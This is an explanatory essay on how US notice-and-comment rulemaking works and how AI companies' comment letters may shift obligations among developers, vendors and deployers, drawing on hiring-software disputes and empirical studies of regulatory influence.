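# How industry comment letters shape who bears responsibility in AI rules

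## How notice and comment works, and who the parties in an AI supply chain are

US agencies make most of their binding regulations through notice and comment. An agency publishes a draft rule, takes written comments from anyone, and must consider them before issuing the final version. Companies that expect the rule to apply to them often send long letters asking for changes to particular obligations, the binding requirements that specify who must do what. In rules about artificial intelligence, the dispute is often over who should bear an obligation. Several firms usually stand between the people who trained a model and the person whose job application or medical treatment it affects, and each can argue that a duty belongs to one of the others.

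In the spring of 2024 a Deaf woman applied for promotion to seasonal manager at Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, where she had led a large remote team for three tax seasons. Intuit sent her to a video interview on a platform run by HireVue, a Utah firm that sells hiring assessments. She asked for human captioning. Intuit told her that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue's software, but she says the option was not there. In August she received an automated rejection, and a later email advised her to give more concise answers and practise active listening. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) took up her case and alleges in its *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) that HireVue's software probably transcribed her speech badly and marked her down based on the transcript. The ACLU has no direct evidence that software scored her, but infers that it did. HireVue denied the allegations, according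 to New England Biz Law Update (2025).

Several companies are involved in a scored interview of this kind. In a guide for its customers, HireVue describes three stages. Rev.ai's speech-to-text product turns the recording into text. A language model that Meta released openly, and that HireVue trained further on more than 1.5 million interview transcripts, processes the text. A HireVue scoring model then converts the result into marks for qualities such as adaptability, and the employer decides how to use the marks. If a system like this did fail a deaf applicant, which firm should have tested the transcription on deaf speakers, which one owes her an explanation, and which one pays? HireVue tells its customers that the employer "bears primary compliance obligations", but the ACLU named both companies. An agency that writes a rule for such systems has to answer these questions, and it does so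 through the procedure described below.

### From draft to binding rule

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the steps federal agencies follow to make rules. Congress writes a statute, often a broad one, and the agency fills in the detail within the powers the statute gives it.

Agencies do much of their work on a rule before the public sees a draft. An agency may start because Congress told it to, or because of an accident, a lawsuit or a petition from a company. Officials then gather information through informal conversations with interested people and organisations, as the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) explains. Some agencies publish an advance notice that invites views on whether and how to regulate. Three agencies (the environmental, workplace-safety and consumer-finance regulators) must also convene a panel of small businesses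 if the rule would burden such firms heavily, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *The Federal Rulemaking Process and Small Business Consideration* (2024). If the draft is "significant", a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), reviews it, generally within 90 days. Outside groups can ask to meet OIRA staff, who mostly listen without debating and log the meeting online, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Inside the Federal Rulemaking Process* (2021) describes. A letter sent at this stage can shape the draft's wording before rivals have a text to compare it with.

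The agency then publishes the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It must state its legal authority, and it sets out its reasons, its data and usually the full text of the rule. A company can then argue about particular words, for example by asking the agency to strike "developer" from a clause or to add an exemption for firms that only supply a component.

The Act sets no minimum comment period. An executive order recommends at least 60 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025). Agencies tend to allow 30 to 60 days, and sometimes 180 or more for a complicated rule. They don't have to read late letters or open a second round for replies, so a long technical letter that arrives on the last day may get no public reply from anyone who disagrees with it.

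States run their own versions of the procedure, and Colorado's current rulemaking shows how much timing can matter. Colorado's 2026 law places duties on both developers and deployers of automated decision-making technology (ADMT), software whose output makes or guides decisions about individuals. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the office took informal comments until 13 July 2026 and filed its draft rules on 11 August. Letters that arrived by 4 September could influence a revised draft due later that month, while later letters, accepted until the end of the hearing, could influence only the final text. A community group that learned of the rule in October therefore had one chance to be heard, compared with three for a company whose lawyers were already following the subject.

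After the comment period closes, the agency must base its decision on the record, not on the number of letters for and against. The record consists of the comments, scientific data, expert opinions and facts the agency has collected since the start. A letter can therefore influence the decision by adding something useful to the record, such as new data or a problem that officials had not noticed. The agency can then drop the rule, keep it or change it. For a major change, it may need to publish a supplementary proposal and take comments again. It can go straight to a final rule if the change is minor or a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal. That test matters when a duty moves between parties. If a draft requires developers to do the testing but the final rule requires hospitals to do it, the hospitals may fairly object that the draft gave them no reason to comment.

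The final rule comes with a statement of its basis and purpose, in which the agency sets out the facts behind the rule, explains why it rejected the alternatives and responds to the major criticisms in the comments. OIRA reviews significant rules a second time at this stage and may consider alternatives that commenters proposed. Rules generally take effect no sooner than 30 days after publication, or 60 days for major ones, and Congress can void a new rule by resolution.

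People and companies harmed by the rule can then go to court. A judge can set the rule aside if the agency exceeded its powers, skipped a required step or acted arbitrarily, and the rule usually goes back to the agency to be fixed. A company that has put its data and its reading of the statute into the docket, the public file of the rulemaking, has already prepared much of its case. That preparation became more valuable in June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) recounts how the decision ended forty years in which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. If an agency rejects a company's argument that a statute does not cover AI developers, the company can now take that argument to a judge who will interpret the statute independently.

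### What binds and what does not

Many of the letters that AI companies send to Washington respond to a request for information rather than a draft rule. Such a request asks for public views before any draft exists, and sometimes no draft follows. The advance notice mentioned above is a borderline case, but an agency that issues one must still publish a proposed rule before a final one, according to Regulation Writers' *Regulatory Glossary*.

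Research can easily conflate the two kinds of docket. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) mixes proposed rules with requests for information in its set of 40 federal AI dockets from ten agencies. The dockets held 13,698 comments, of which the study kept 2,664 as substantive. It included only dockets that drew a government response, such as a guidance document, white paper or report. A letter in a docket that led only to such a document may persuade every official who reads it without changing anyone's legal duties.

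One such report dealt with who should answer for AI. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked for views on AI accountability and published its conclusions in March 2024. Some commenters wanted oversight to fall on the organisations that use AI, others on those that build it. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), NTIA concluded that both should be accountable and left the exact division for others to work out. The report placed no new requirements on companies.

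Guidance lies between a report and a rule, and in it an agency explains how it reads an existing law. Because guidance may not impose new requirements, it does not need notice and comment, so an agency can issue or withdraw it quickly. An agency has to go through notice and comment again to repeal a binding rule. In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, explained in a guidance document that the usual legal test for hiring practices that disadvantage a protected group also covers algorithmic tools. The EEOC took the document off its website on 27 January 2025, a week into a new administration.

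The European Commission also consults the public, but for major laws it does so while preparing a proposal, normally over twelve weeks. Letters sent at this stage affect the proposal, which the European Parliament and the member governments then amend and adopt. For the more detailed measures that the Commission adopts itself, it usually publishes the draft for four weeks of feedback. It issues summaries of the feedback it receives. The EU has no general counterpart to the Administrative Procedure Act, and a commenter whose objection goes unanswered has no claim in court like the American one.

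### The parties

Throughout, "upstream" means towards the original developer of a model, and "downstream" means towards the organisation that uses it and the people it affects. The scored interview has a party at every position in this chain.

| Party | Definition | In a HireVue-scored interview |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds an AI model or system, or offers it to others | Meta (language model), Rev.ai (transcription) |
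| Midstream developer | Builds another firm's model or component into its own product and supplies that product | HireVue |
| Vendor | Runs an AI system on a deployer's behalf | HireVue |
| Deployer | Uses an AI system in its own decisions or services | The employer |
| Affected person | Bears the result | The applicant |

HireVue appears twice because one firm can hold several roles. Firms also move between roles. As NTIA noted, a deployer that fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on its own data, becomes a developer of the altered system. An acquisition can have the same effect. Workday, a human-resources software company with more than 11,500 client organisations, bought the maker of the HiredScore screening tools in 2024 and now has to defend those tools in court alongside its own.

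A company's label also depends on the law. HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) describes the company as a "provider" under the EU's AI Act, which is roughly a developer in this vocabulary. Its customer guide describes it as a "data processor" under European privacy law, with the employer as the "data controller" who carries the main duties. HireVue also tells customers that whether New York City's law on automated hiring tools covers its scores depends on how heavily the employer relies on them. Comment letters therefore often focus on definitions, because changing a few words there can move every obligation in the rule to a different party without changing the obligations themselves.

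### Five kinds of responsibility

A firm can be "responsible" for an AI system in at least five senses, and a rule can assign each of them separately.

HireVue reports that it tests its scoring models for adverse impact before release. One of its measures is the four-fifths rule, which flags a tool when one group's pass rate is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's. HireVue also reports an average word error rate below 10 per cent for its English transcription, but an average can hide much higher rates for some speakers. The ACLU cites research in which several speech-recognition systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, though that research does not show how HireVue's system handled this applicant's voice. The employer, not HireVue, sets the pass mark, and the share of each group that passes depends on it. So even if a vendor tests its scores thoroughly,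 the effect of the pass mark may go untested.

Documentation means recording what a system is for, how it performed and where it fails, and passing the record on. NTIA wanted developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to report back on changes and actual effects. Without such a duty, a firm may never share its test results. In June 2026 Law360 reported that a federal judge had ruled that attorney-client privilege covered Workday's bias-testing data, so the job applicants suing the company could not obtain it.

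Notice to affected people means telling them that software is assessing them and, under some rules, how to object. The deployer is usually in contact with these people but can seldom explain a score. In HireVue's arrangement, a candidate who wants to challenge a result goes to the employer, which can then ask HireVue how the scoring works.

Monitoring after release depends on knowing what happened to people. HireVue checks for unequal outcomes using demographic data from the employer, when the employer supplies it. Meta receives no data because its language model runs on HireVue's servers, so it would have no way to monitor hiring outcomes even if a rule required it to.

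Liability determines who pays for harm, and courts may assign it under statutes much older than any AI rule. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, often within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but no employers. The main federal law against job discrimination covers "any agent" of an employer, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case proceed on that basis, reasoning that the software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" when it recommended some candidates and rejected others. Chang argues that this theory survives the EEOC's withdrawal of its guidance because it rests on the words of the statute and the ordinary law of agency. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that Lin let most of the amended claims proceed in June 2026, while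 Workday maintained that its tools do not make hiring decisions. In November the company asked her to stop applicants from suing as a group, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". She will hear the request on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

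A single rule could divide all five responsibilities among the firms in the chain. Suppose an employer hires a recruitment firm to run HireVue's scored interviews. An imaginary rule requires Rev.ai to document its error rates for different groups of speakers, HireVue to test the finished product, the recruitment firm to monitor the results, and the employer to notify candidates. Whichever firm's breach caused the harm is liable. If Rev.ai then writes a persuasive letter and the regulator deletes the documentation duty, the other firms' obligations stay the same on paper. HireVue still has to find out how the transcription performs on deaf speakers, but it must now recruit the speakers and run the trials itself. If it doesn't, the employer can't tell a rejected candidate whether the software understood her.

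## Whether comment letters change final rules

When a company asks an agency to drop a duty or shift it to someone else, its letter goes in the docket with the draft and final rules, so anyone can compare the request with the outcome. Political scientists, lawyers and economists have made such comparisons for about thirty years. They still disagree about how much letters change rules and whether companies benefit more from writing them than other people do.

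Much of the disagreement among studies comes from how they measure influence. Some researchers read the requests in the letters and look for each one in the final rule. Others use software to compare wording, follow the agency's own citations, or track single obligations from the draft to the final text. The studies below cover environmental, financial, energy and other federal regulation, but none tested AI rules specifically. Their results apply to AI only as far as agencies treat AI companies the way they have treated cement makers and listed firms.

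### Reading the requests against the final rule

The oldest method is hand-coding, in which a reader notes what commenters asked for, compares the draft with the final rule, and records whether the agency made the change. An early example, Marissa Martino Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), covered 11 rules from three agencies. According to the review of earlier work in Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* (2013), Golden concluded that comments seldom led to significant changes and that it made no difference who had sent them. Agencies did tend to make a change when commenters agreed that it was needed. Shapiro also describes a 2004 study of 42 rules by William West, who found significant changes in 16 but could not be sure that comments had caused them.

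Later work found more influence. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the content of the final rules but other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

Few people outside the affected industries had heard of these rules, so the result may not apply to better-known ones. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, a related analysis of 40 rules and 1,444 interest-group comments, Yackee (2006) found that attention from Congress constrained the groups' influence, while attention from the president did not. Comment letters may therefore have less influence on a rule about AI hiring tools that prompts congressional hearings than on an obscure rule about air permits.

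Shapiro studied 12 prominent rules that US agencies finished between 2008 and 2011, each with an expected economic effect of at least $100 million a year. The rules drew an average of 1,126 comments each. Agencies arrange their published replies to comments by issue, and Shapiro's assistants recorded 708 issues. For each one, they noted whether the commenters wanted more regulation, less regulation or a clarification, and how the agency responded.

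Agencies agreed with the commenter on 42 per cent of the issues, but on 9 per cent of those they changed nothing, because they thought the draft already met the point or because the statute forbade the change. They therefore made changes on a little under four issues in ten, not on 42 per cent as the abstract reports. Agencies agreed with 54 per cent of requests to clarify confusing language and with 38 per cent of requests for a real change in policy. Requests for looser rules succeeded slightly more often than requests for stricter ones (41 against 35 per cent), but the gap is small enough to be chance.

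Legal arguments succeeded least often. Agencies accepted 6 of 42 claims that they lacked the power to issue a rule, compared with 99 of 341 arguments about costs and benefits. They also wrote longer replies to the legal arguments they rejected, averaging 552 words against 207 for other rejected points. Shapiro suspects that the commenters never expected to persuade the agency and that both sides were preparing for a lawsuit. His data would also miss cases where a legal argument fully persuaded the agency, because the agency would withdraw the draft and there would be no final rule to count. An AI developer's claim that a statute does not cover developers would therefore probably count as a failure in his data, even if a judge later accepted it.

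Hand-coding means that a person has understood each request, but it is slow, so samples tend to be small. Shapiro left out four rules with more than 2,500 comments each, which were among the most contested, because collecting the data would have taken too long. He also worked from the agencies' own summaries, so the 708 exclude any objection that an agency failed to mention. Researchers must also decide whom to credit when dozens of organisations ask for the same thing. Judge-Lord, in *Policy Influence*, groups commenters into lobbying coalitions and records whether each coalition got the outcome it sought, so a shared success is counted only once.

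### Comparing the wording

Software can compare passages in dockets too long for any team to read. It turns each passage into a list of numbers and calculates how similar two lists are. A common score, cosine similarity, is 1 for identical passages and close to 0 for passages with nothing in common. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), a study of corporate gifts to non-profits, Marianne Bertrand and colleagues used textual similarity to compare firms' comments with the agency's discussion in the final rule. A high score suggests that the agency paid attention to the firm's argument.

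*Comments that Count* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that shared wording between a comment letter and a final rule doesn't show that the agency accepted the letter's argument. An agency that rejects a proposal has to describe it first, often in words close to the commenter's own. A letter and a final rule can also share phrases because both took them from the draft rule or the statute behind it. For example, a letter that quotes three paragraphs of the draft in order to attack them will closely resemble a final rule that kept all three.

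The opposite mistake occurs when software compares the draft with the final rule to see what changed. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, used cosine similarity to compare draft and final rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their program treated a score of 0.95 or more as no change, 0.85 to 0.95 as a light edit, 0.55 to 0.85 as a substantive modification, and anything lower as a deletion. To check how well this worked, they read 150 pairs of draft and final obligations without seeing the scores and judged whether a regulated party would have to behave differently under the final text.

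The two readers agreed closely on whether a change was editorial or substantive. Their kappa was 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The program's kappa against their joint verdict was 0.137. Among 116 obligations that had drawn many comments, the program classed 58 as lightly edited. The readers reduced that number to 15, judging nearly all the others to be substantive changes that left most of the words in place. The program was better at identifying obligations that were unchanged, new or removed, but the distinction between rewording a duty and changing it is the one that matters to companies writing letters.

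### Following the letters an agency cites

Agencies often name the letters they are answering, so researchers can connect a particular letter with a particular change. Du and colleagues did this for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets and lists the relevant letters in footnotes. They collected 6,621 distinct letters about 25 corporate governance rules that the SEC finalized between 2007 and 2023, excluding more than 400,000 copies of form letters.

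One study used OpenAI's GPT-4 to sort comment letters by whether they favoured company managers or shareholders, and to find the changes between each draft and final rule, which the researchers then checked by hand. They found 49 material changes, such as a dropped provision or a new threshold, and 100 minor ones. Of the 49 material changes, 28 favoured managers, 13 favoured shareholders and 8 were neutral.

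In an insider trading rule, the SEC proposed that directors and officers wait 120 days after adopting a trading plan before trading under it. The final rule cut the wait to as little as 90 days. The footnotes cite Chevron, FedEx and the US Chamber of Commerce among those who thought 120 days too long, and the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, among those who wanted a longer wait. Chevron's letter therefore gains a point, and the AFL-CIO's loses one. A letter's final score is the number of changes in its favor minus the number against it. Subtracting the losses matters because the SEC often cites a letter to disagree with it.

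Public companies wrote 327 of the letters, and 96 per cent of those favoured managers. The SEC cited about 61 per cent of the companies' letters in its final rules, against under 7 per cent of letters from individuals. Comparing letters on the same rule, Du and colleagues found that a public company's letter scored 0.354 higher than an academic's, or about one extra favourable change for every three letters. The gap was similar whether or not they controlled for a letter's length and quality. Letters from trade associations and institutional investors were cited more than academics' letters but had no significant advantage in favourable changes, so business status alone can't explain which letters succeeded.

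Citations alone are a poor sign that a comment letter succeeded. The average letter in the SEC sample got 1.5 citations, but appeared in the discussion of only 0.10 material changes that went its way and 0.06 that went against it. Alexander Love's *Hearing, not heeding* (2026) examined the same problem across the government, using 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Tran and colleagues report that roughly two-thirds of the citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that officials do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping the policy they wanted.

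### Following single obligations

A long rule can contain hundreds of obligations, and an agency can soften one without changing the others, so Fan and Yao analysed each obligation separately. From a collection of 786,197 comments to the EPA, they chose 36 rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, favouring those that had drawn a lot of attention. They used a language model to extract the obligations from the draft and final texts and to match comments to the obligations they addressed. When they checked samples by hand, they accepted 63 of 66 extracted obligations, and their own matching of comments to obligations agreed well with the model's.

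Seven of the rulemakings had no usable obligations in the draft, so the results are based on 29 rulemakings with 12,243 draft obligations. Commenters addressed 684 of these (5.6 per cent), and five or more commenters addressed 168. The EPA revised 69.0 per cent of those 168 obligations and 51.5 per cent of the others.

That looks like a sizeable effect, but some rulemakings may attract more comments and also change more for reasons unrelated to the comments. To allow for this, Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking. Across all 29 rulemakings, the odds of revision (the chance of revision divided by the chance of no revision) were about 2.1 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations. Within a rulemaking, the ratio fell to 1.54, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.83 to 2.87. The sample is too small to tell whether comments make no difference or nearly triple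 the odds.

Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation didn't seem to matter either. The EPA revised 62.3 per cent of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3 per cent of those that at least one supported, a difference that could be due to chance. Some obligations had both supporters and opponents, which makes the comparison less clear, but the result is still evidence against the idea that comments work like votes.

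A gap in the data particularly affects company letters. Organisations often send long submissions as attached files, and Fan and Yao could analyse only about a third of the comments in their 36 rulemakings. They recovered the text of 1,634 attachments. Some obligations that seem to have drawn no comment may have been addressed in a detailed industry letter that the software did not process.

Researchers also disagree on how much drafts change. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey paired 954 proposed rules with their final versions and found that 32 per cent of the draft obligations survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared, about 2,050 reappeared with modifications, and the final rules contained about 6,700 obligations with no counterpart in the draft. Leahey concludes that the process filters obligations more than it edits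 them. Fan and Yao, however, counted 210 deletions among their 12,243 obligations, under 2 per cent.

The two samples differ, but the wide gap between the results is probably due more to the matching methods. Leahey's software breaks an obligation into who must do it, the verb "must" or "may", the action and its object, and treats a heavily rewritten obligation as gone. Fan and Yao's software finds the most similar sentence anywhere in the final rule. When they required the match to be in the same numbered section, the share of obligations classed as modified rose from 27.4 to 61.8 per cent, because the EPA often renumbers provisions without changing them. Leahey acknowledges that a duty can keep its substance after its wording changes. The claim that most draft obligations vanish is unreliable until readers have checked a large sample. His finding that "must" rarely turns into "may" (0.6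 per cent of surviving obligations made that change) is less affected by this problem, though it also leaves out duties that the agency heavily rewrote.

### One duty, four verdicts

An invented example shows how far the methods can diverge. Suppose an agency drafts a rule for software that scores recorded job interviews, and the draft includes this sentence: "The developer must test the system's error rates for each group of speakers before anyone uses the system." A speech-recognition company writes that employers should do the testing because they know their own applicants. Its trade association sends a similar letter. A disability organisation asks the agency to keep the duty with the developer because employers cannot examine the software. A White House reviewer, who has read none of the letters, tells the agency that the duty belongs with employers. The final rule keeps the sentence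 but changes "developer" to "deployer". In its explanation, the agency cites the trade association as supporting the change and the disability organisation as opposing it, but doesn't mention the company.

| Method | What the researcher sees | Verdict on the company's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coding | The final rule does what the company asked | Complete success |
| Text similarity | 17 of the sentence's 18 words are the same | Nothing changed |
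| Citation tracing | The agency cites the association and not the company | No influence; the association gets the credit |
| Tracking the obligation, with human readers | A different party must now act; three comments addressed the duty | Revised, but grouped with the lightly discussed obligations |

The simplest version of the method counts how often each word appears, so the similarity can be calculated by hand. In each sentence, "the" appears three times and 15 other words appear once. Multiplying the two sentences' counts for each word and adding the results gives 23, with 9 from "the" and 14 from the other shared words. Comparing a sentence with itself gives 24. The cosine similarity is 23 divided by 24, or 0.96, which is in the range that Fan and Yao's program treated as unchanged. Their software represents sentences in a more sophisticated way and would produce a different number,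 but it has the same problem because a sentence's whole legal effect can depend on a single noun.

None of the four methods detects the influence of the reviewer, who caused the change in this example. Hand-coding would count the change as a success for the company, even though the result would have been the same if the company had sent no letter.

The example also shows a limit of these studies that matters for AI. Most of them measure whether a rule became stricter or looser. Moving a test from developer to deployer does neither, because it shifts the burden without changing the total amount of regulation. Shapiro's coding would capture the request, since he looked at whether commenters wanted less regulation for themselves. A study that recorded only whether the whole rule became stricter would miss it. Fan and Yao's readers would notice the move, but their "modified" category doesn't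 distinguish a duty that moved to another party from one that got weaker.

### Whether the letters caused the changes

A comment letter changed a rule if the rule would have been different without it. Nobody can observe that other version of the rule, and a final text can match a letter for several reasons other than the letter's influence.

An agency might propose a stricter rule than it wants so that it can make concessions later. Suppose it wants AI developers to report serious failures within 15 days. It proposes 5 days, companies ask for 30, and the final rule sets 15, which looks like a compromise. Researchers who hand-code rule changes would record a gain for industry, and those who trace citations would credit every company that complained, although the agency got the deadline it wanted. Shapiro raises this possibility for his own results and notes that an agency may also look for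 concessions that leave the core of the rule unchanged.

Brian Libgober's *Strategic Proposals, Endogenous Comments, and Bias in Rulemaking* (2020) examines rulemaking in which agencies choose their drafts with the likely reaction in mind and the comments depend on the draft. This makes the influence of comments hard to measure. An agency that favours an industry can satisfy it in the draft, so the industry asks for little and wins few changes. An agency that dislikes the same industry can draft harshly and then concede a lot. Counting concessions would therefore wrongly suggest that the industry had captured the second agency rather than the first.

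Du and colleagues argue against the suspicion that the comment process is only for show. They point out that courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored serious comments, and that a retreat planned in advance would not explain why some kinds of letter succeed much more often than others. They also measured how the commenting companies' shares moved, relative to the market, over the three days around the release of a final rule. When the SEC had cited a company's letter in discussing a change that favoured managers, as the letter had requested, the company's shares fell by 0.718 per cent on average. The shares of the other commenting companies rose by 0.676 per cent. Du and colleagues infer that investors learned from the release that these managers had succeeded in weakening a rule meant to protect shareholders. If the softening had been a foregone conclusion, the release would not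 have been news to investors and prices would not have moved.

The test is evidence against staged concessions that investors had already seen through, but it is weaker evidence against ones that fooled them. An agency could plan its concessions in private, and the market would still react on the day it revealed them. The companies with successful letters might also have been the ones the rule hurt most, and their investors might have been disappointed that the SEC hadn't softened it further. Du and colleagues checked this by looking at earlier dates. Those companies' shares had risen when the SEC published the draft and fallen when the letters went in, the reverse of what this explanation predicts. But these movements were small, and most were not statistically significant.

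Their scoring also gave letters asking for leniency more chances to collect points than letters asking for strictness, because more than half of the material changes favoured managers. If the SEC had intended to soften its drafts anyway, every cited letter that wanted softer rules would have scored well. Du and colleagues say they do not claim that the letters themselves had a causal effect. They treat the letters as the visible part of a wider effort that may include private meetings.

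People other than commenters can also change a rule. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through White House review and found that lobbying during the review was associated with changes to the text. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. If a firm sends a letter and also visits the White House, either could have caused a revision. Elections may also affect how agencies respond to comments. In Shapiro's sample, agencies agreed with commenters on 61 per cent of issues in the three rules that the Bush administration finished and 34 per cent in the nine from the Obama years. Three rules are too few to say much about either president, but the effect of a change of government could easily be mistaken for a difference in the quality of the letters.

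Fan and Yao's data are the clearest evidence that many revisions have a source other than comments. The EPA revised roughly 6,300 of the 12,243 draft obligations. Even if it revised all 684 that had a matching comment, more than 5,600 of the revised obligations, nearly nine in ten, had none. Some of those may have drawn comments in attachments that the software could not read. The agency may have revised others because it changed a definition that a commenter had criticized, and one definition can govern dozens of obligations. These explanations are unlikely to account for all 5,600 cases.

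The studies may therefore exaggerate the influence of letters, but they can also understate it. If a letter persuades an agency to keep a duty despite pressure to delete it, there is no change to count. If a letter scares an agency into abandoning a draft, there is no final rule to compare with the draft. An agency that learned a company's objections in the last rulemaking may also write the next draft to avoid them, so the most influential developer could be one that doesn't need to send a letter.

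A comment letter might change a rule by informing the agency or by threatening it with action in the courts or Congress. In *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Libgober and Rashin (2023) hand-coded comments on high-stakes financial rules to see which of these they did. According to Fan and Yao, they found that most comments were purely informational and few contained threats. That fits Shapiro's result that agencies readily fix confusing language but rarely give way to claims that they lack legal power. An agency may not know how a speech-recognition system fails in a noisy room, for example, and can benefit from being told. Still, when a company with a large legal department sends a polite technical letter, a threat may be implicit.

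### Which findings survive a change of method

Agencies change their draft rules, often in ways that matter. All 12 rules Shapiro studied changed, the SEC made about two material changes per rule, and the EPA revised around half of its draft obligations. In 1992, Donald Elliott, a former EPA general counsel, compared notice and comment to Kabuki theatre, and studies of small samples in the following years seemed to support him. Newer and larger datasets make it hard to argue that drafts are effectively final, but they don't rule out that comments have little to do with the changes.

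Studies using different methods also find that agencies refuse or set aside most of what commenters request. The agencies Shapiro studied turned down about six in ten substantive requests, and Love found that two-thirds of citations came without a responsive change. Shapiro counted issues and Love counted citations, so the similarity between the figures may be partly luck, but the pattern appears in samples that are years apart, and Love's is seventy times the size of Shapiro's. Tran and colleagues, who reviewed studies that use software to analyze large numbers of comments, describe the link between commenters' requests and the content of final rules as weak at best.

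Studies disagree about whether business has an advantage. Golden found none in 1998, and a 2002 study of the SEC by David Nixon and colleagues found little evidence of one. Yackee and Yackee then found a clear advantage across several agencies. So did Wendy Wagner and colleagues in a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution, where changes after the draft were four times as likely to favour business as anyone else. More recently, Du and colleagues used a more precise method and many more letters, and their results contradict the 2002 SEC finding, at least for rules on corporate governance. Overall, agencies seem to cite companies more often than individuals, and the final text seems to move more often in the companies' direction.

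Fan and Yao's obligation-level results don't settle whose comments change final rules. The federal comment portal removes organisations' names from the data it releases, so they had to guess from submission titles which commenters were organisations, and they could not identify companies reliably. By that guess, organisations made up the majority of commenters on 87 per cent of heavily discussed obligations that received only light edits, against 57 per cent of those that changed in substance. Taken at face value, this would mean that organisations mostly secure light edits. Under a stricter way of guessing, only 4 of 111 obligations had an organisational majority, too few to test anything. Within a single rulemaking, the pattern was too uncertain to support a conclusion. The EPA study therefore gives reason to doubt how much comments change rules in general, but little evidence about whose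 comments change them.

No study here supports a figure for the share of changes that letters caused. Tracing influence on AI rules therefore depends on evidence that large samples leave out, above all the order of events. The case for influence is good if a regulator's first public draft makes developers responsible for testing, a developer's letter proposes unusual wording that moves the duty to deployers, and the next draft adopts that wording with an explanation that answers the letter. The case is weaker if the same wording had appeared in another state's law the year before, or if deployers had asked for the duty themselves.

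## Why some commenters have more influence than others

Companies that wrote to the SEC won more favourable changes than academics did, even after researchers allowed for the length and quality of the letters, so better drafting can't explain the whole gap. Scholars have offered four other explanations: companies hold information that the agency needs, they can sue it, they talk to officials outside the comment period, and other organisations repeat their arguments. A company with one of these advantages often has all of them, so it is hard to measure the effect of each.

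### Information

Agencies often depend mainly on the industries they regulate to learn how those industries work. A letter that supplies a missing fact, such as the cost of a test or the way a product fails, gives officials a reason to change the draft and something in the record to justify the change. Tran and colleagues report on a survey by Rachel Topazian and colleagues in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments containing data and technical recommendations.

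Companies gain some of their influence by being useful. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) explains how this advantage can turn into control through information capture, in which a participant gains influence by supplying more technical material than other participants or the agency can match or check.

An agency has to consider every comment it receives, however long, so a commenter gains nothing by being brief and can leave everyone else to work out which points matter. An appeal court, by contrast, limits the length of a brief, and even its margins and font, which forces lawyers to choose their best points. As the record grows, a small charity has to pay for more expert time to follow it, while the issues become too technical to interest its donors or the press. When it eventually gives up, the agency has nobody to tell it which of the industry's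 points are trivial or wrong, and the only people likely to sue are on the industry's side.

Information capture doesn't require anyone to bribe or even persuade an official. Wagner argues that it can occur even when officials are determined to resist it, and when the company has no plan to overwhelm anyone. Agencies also contribute to the problem when they write hundreds of pages of technical justification for a rule, which can wear out opponents and judges.

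Suppose a state agency drafts a rule requiring that interview-scoring software be tested on disabled speakers, and a software company replies with 300 pages on microphone quality and the statistics of small samples. A disability organisation with one lawyer knows how the software treats its members, but it would need a speech scientist to check the company's claims. If the organisation can't afford one, the agency will get only the company's account of the technical questions.

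Wagner based the theory on court decisions and pollution rules. In November 2026, Tran and colleagues examined it for AI, using the substantive letters from their federal dockets. They used a language model to extract every citation, then compared how many sources each type of commenter cited in letters of equal length. A business letter of typical length cited about four sources and a civil society letter about nine, or 2.3 times as many (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 3.0). Universities cited 2.4 times as many as businesses, trade associations cited 1.7 times as many, and only individuals cited fewer than businesses.

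Businesses relied mainly on websites, a category that ranges from technical reports to company blog posts. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate that businesses did. Tran and colleagues conclude that their data give little support to the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They use the political scientist Roger Pielke's terms to describe businesses as "issue advocates", who argue from their own experience and standing, and civil society groups as "honest brokers", who bring in varied evidence and leave more options open.

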